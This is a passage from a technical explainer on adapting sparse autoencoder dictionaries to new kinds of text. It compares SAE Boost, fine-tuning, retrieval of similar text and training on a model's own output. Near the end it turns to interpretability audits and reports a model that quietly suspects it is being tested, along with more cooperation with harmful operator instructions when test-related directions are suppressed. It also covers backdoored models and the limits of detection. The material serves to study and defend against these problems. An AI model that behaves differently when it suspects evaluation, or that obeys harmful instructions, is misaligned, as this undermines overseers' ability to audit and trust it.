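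The researcher compared this with two small SAEs. One learned from the textbooks alone and preserved the model's predictions about as well as fine-tuning did. The other learned to predict the general SAE's reconstruction error, so that its output could be added to the general SAE's. It preserved predictions slightly less well, but learned rarer features that were less like the existing ones. In a blind test, two people rated how specific the features were to the subject, and those learned from the error scored higher than those learned from the textbooks alone.

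*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) applies the same idea with much more data. Its method, SAE Boost, has three steps.

1. Freeze the general SAE, and compute its reconstruction x̂ and its error e = x − x̂ for each activation x on the new kind of text.
2. Train a second SAE to read x and predict e. It has 1,024 features, of which about five are active on each token.
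3. On later inputs, add the outputs of the two SAEs.

They tested this on Russian text, chemistry and United Nations debates, with a billion training tokens for each. The table gives the results for Russian with Qwen 2.5 7B. The third method adds 1,024 features to the old SAE and trains only those, to reconstruct whole activations.

| Method | Explained variance, Russian | L0, Russian | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
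|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.455 | 57 | 0.720 | 50 |
| SAE Boost | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 | 50 |
| New features in the old SAE | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 | 52 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 50 | 0.517 | 66 |

Full fine-tuning was the best on Russian by a wide margin, and it used the fewest features there. But it raised the unexplained variance on general text from 28% to 48%. It changed the dictionary much more than in the textbook experiment, probably because it used at least 100 times as much text. Someone who keeps a copy of the old SAE can avoid the loss by using that copy on general text, but only if they know which inputs are general text. This doesn't work for mixed or unidentified inputs, which an auditor may most want to check.

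SAE Boost avoids this loss only if it has enough training data. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the new features could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. Beyond about 200 million tokens, the reduction was less than 1%. Researchers can easily collect that much Russian text, but probably not that much text in which a model deceives its users.

The first SAE stays frozen, so its mistakes remain. In the three-dimensional example from the start, the false "legal citations" feature led the SAE to reconstruct the activation (2, 1, 2) as (2, 1.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0, −0.6, 1.2). A second SAE could learn a feature that adds exactly this missing vector, making the combined reconstruction perfect. But the legal feature would still be active on text without legal citations, and the new feature would represent the missing concept minus the false one. An auditor would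 see no remaining error, but neither of these two active features would correctly describe the input.

### Finding and weighting rare examples

Researchers often have only a small sample of the text they care about. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, use such a sample to search a general collection for similar passages, then fine-tune an SAE on those passages. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. An SAE fine-tuned on this text preserved Gemma 2B's predictions on physics better than one fine-tuned on the whole collection.

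The SAEs were tested on physics papers and on physics instructions, which have a different format. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keywords, especially on the instructions. Repeated training on the original sample helped on papers but hurt on instructions, so the SAE had probably learned something about the format of papers as well as about physics. Similarly, if an auditor trains an SAE repeatedly on a few examples of misbehavior, it may learn the format of those examples as well as the misbehavior.

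Even within the retrieved text, the usual average loss favors common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average with

(1/t) ln(average of e^(tL)),

where L is the SAE's loss on a single example and t controls how much the largest losses count. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Their ordinary average is 2, and each gets a quarter of the weight when training updates the SAE. With t = 1, the formula gives about 3.7, and the worst example gets 95% of the weight. As t grows, the result approaches 5, the largest loss.

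In a small model trained on simple stories, this lowered the error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, it increased the share of features devoted to rare words. But a large loss can have causes other than a rare concept, so part of the extra weight may go to the ordinary tokens that Engels and colleagues found SAEs consistently reconstruct badly. Weighting also can't help with a concept that is missing from the training text.

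The most practical test used specialized SAEs trained with the ordinary loss. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. Muhamed and colleagues removed gender-related features and measured accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst, such as male nurses. This accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with general SAEs and to 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on biographies that they had retrieved using five examples.

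Most of this advantage disappeared when they retrained the classifier after removing the features, which gave 89.0% with the general SAEs and 89.5% with the specialized ones. They also used labeled biographies with both genders in both professions to choose which features to remove. Someone who didn't already know that gender was the problem wouldn't have had those labels.

### Training on the model's own text

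A model can also generate the text used to train its SAE. *FaithfulSAE* suggests that outside text may be too unfamiliar to the model, so an SAE trained on it learns features that reflect the text more than the model. In Pythia 2.8B, a base model, 29% of features reappeared when the SAE was trained again with a different seed on the model's own text, compared with 13–22% for three instruction datasets.

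Ordinary web text usually led to even better agreement between seeds than self-generated text. For Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% of features reappeared with self-generated text, 9.4% with one web collection and 10.7% with the Pile. The improvement that Gerasimov and colleagues mention therefore holds when self-generated text is compared with instructions, but generally not when it is compared with web text. SAEs trained on self-generated text did, however, give the best results in 12 of 18 text classification tests. A meaningful feature should also rarely be active on random token sequences, and in five of seven models these SAEs had a smaller share of features that were active on more than 10% of such sequences.

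The generated text also had limited variety. Nearly all the tokens in each model's vocabulary appeared somewhere in it, but for Gemma 2B only 0.4% of them ever appeared as the first token of a text. The method hasn't been tried on chat models. Their behavior depends on what users ask, so their developers would have to supply realistic requests, which again means guessing what inputs the models will receive in deployment.

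### What adaptation costs

Computing power is often the smallest obstacle to adapting a dictionary. Fine-tuning an SAE for Mistral's chat model took less than 1% as many tokens as training one from scratch, and the geometry-adaptive method refits a decoder in seconds. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* maps the activations of a small model onto those of a larger one and uses that mapping to transfer the small model's SAE weights. Starting from the transferred SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for the larger model.

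Feature labels are harder to carry over. A new decoder, as in the geometry-adaptive method, can change a feature's effect on the model, and a new encoder can also change when the feature is active. SAE Boost keeps the old features unchanged but adds 1,024 new ones that need labels. After the model is fine-tuned, even an unchanged dictionary needs new causal tests, as Anthropic's experience with post-training shows.

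Language models can easily write thousands of labels, but good labels for the new features don't guarantee that the dictionary as a whole is easier to understand. Koriagin and colleagues found that labels for their chemistry features predicted the features' activity on chemistry text with an average score of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the original features' labels on general web text. They didn't test whether the original labels still fit on chemistry text.

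### Behavior that nobody has seen

All these remedies need samples of the new inputs or a good guess at them. An auditor who worries that a model will misbehave after some unknown trigger has neither. Retrieval doesn't solve this, because it finds text that resembles the examples someone already has. Searching web text for "deception" would mostly find text about deception, and a model may well produce different activations when it reads about deception than when it deceives someone.

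One option is to train the dictionary on much broader data, including conversations, computer code, many languages and long sessions in which a model uses tools. This should help a lot when the inputs are an unfamiliar kind of text, as with Russian. But if researchers double the training set with unrelated material, a concept found only in the original half becomes half as common, and a dictionary of the same size may drop it to make room for something new.

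A wider dictionary has room for more concepts, but by the rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary needs ten times as many active features to include a concept a tenth as common. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reported that rule, estimated that finding all of a model's features would take much more computing power than training the model did. Widening the dictionary also doesn't help it learn a direction that was never active in the training data.

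The most promising approach is to provoke the misbehavior deliberately. Auditors can use manipulative prompts, stage situations that encourage misbehavior, or fine-tune a copy of the model to misbehave, and then train or test a dictionary on the resulting activations. They need to guess the general kind of misbehavior but not its exact trigger. If the model represents deception in much the same way whatever prompts it, a feature learned from staged deception could also be active during deception that isn't staged.

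Staged examples can differ from real ones in ways that matter, though. In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos Preview, excluding scenarios that openly mentioned testing, the model showed signs of thinking it was being evaluated in 7.6% of its turns, usually without saying so. The figure was about 0.3% in ordinary coding sessions inside the company. In an earlier version of the model, some misbehavior, such as cooperating with an operator's harmful instructions, became modestly more common when Anthropic suppressed directions related to being tested.

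A dictionary trained on staged examples might therefore learn a single feature for misbehavior and suspicion of a test, like the feature that combined "tree" and "sidewalk". The dictionary would reconstruct the staged examples well but be less accurate when the model misbehaves without suspecting a test. Auditors could reduce this risk by adding harmless situations that also look like tests, so that suspicion sometimes occurs without misbehavior.

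If the model has changed, an auditor can compare the old and new weights directly, even without examples of bad behavior. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, which doesn't require retraining a dictionary. In models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other hidden behaviors, the neurons helped an auditor find those behaviors. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The comparison also can't reveal misbehavior that the base model already had, because fine-tuning may have left the responsible neurons unchanged.
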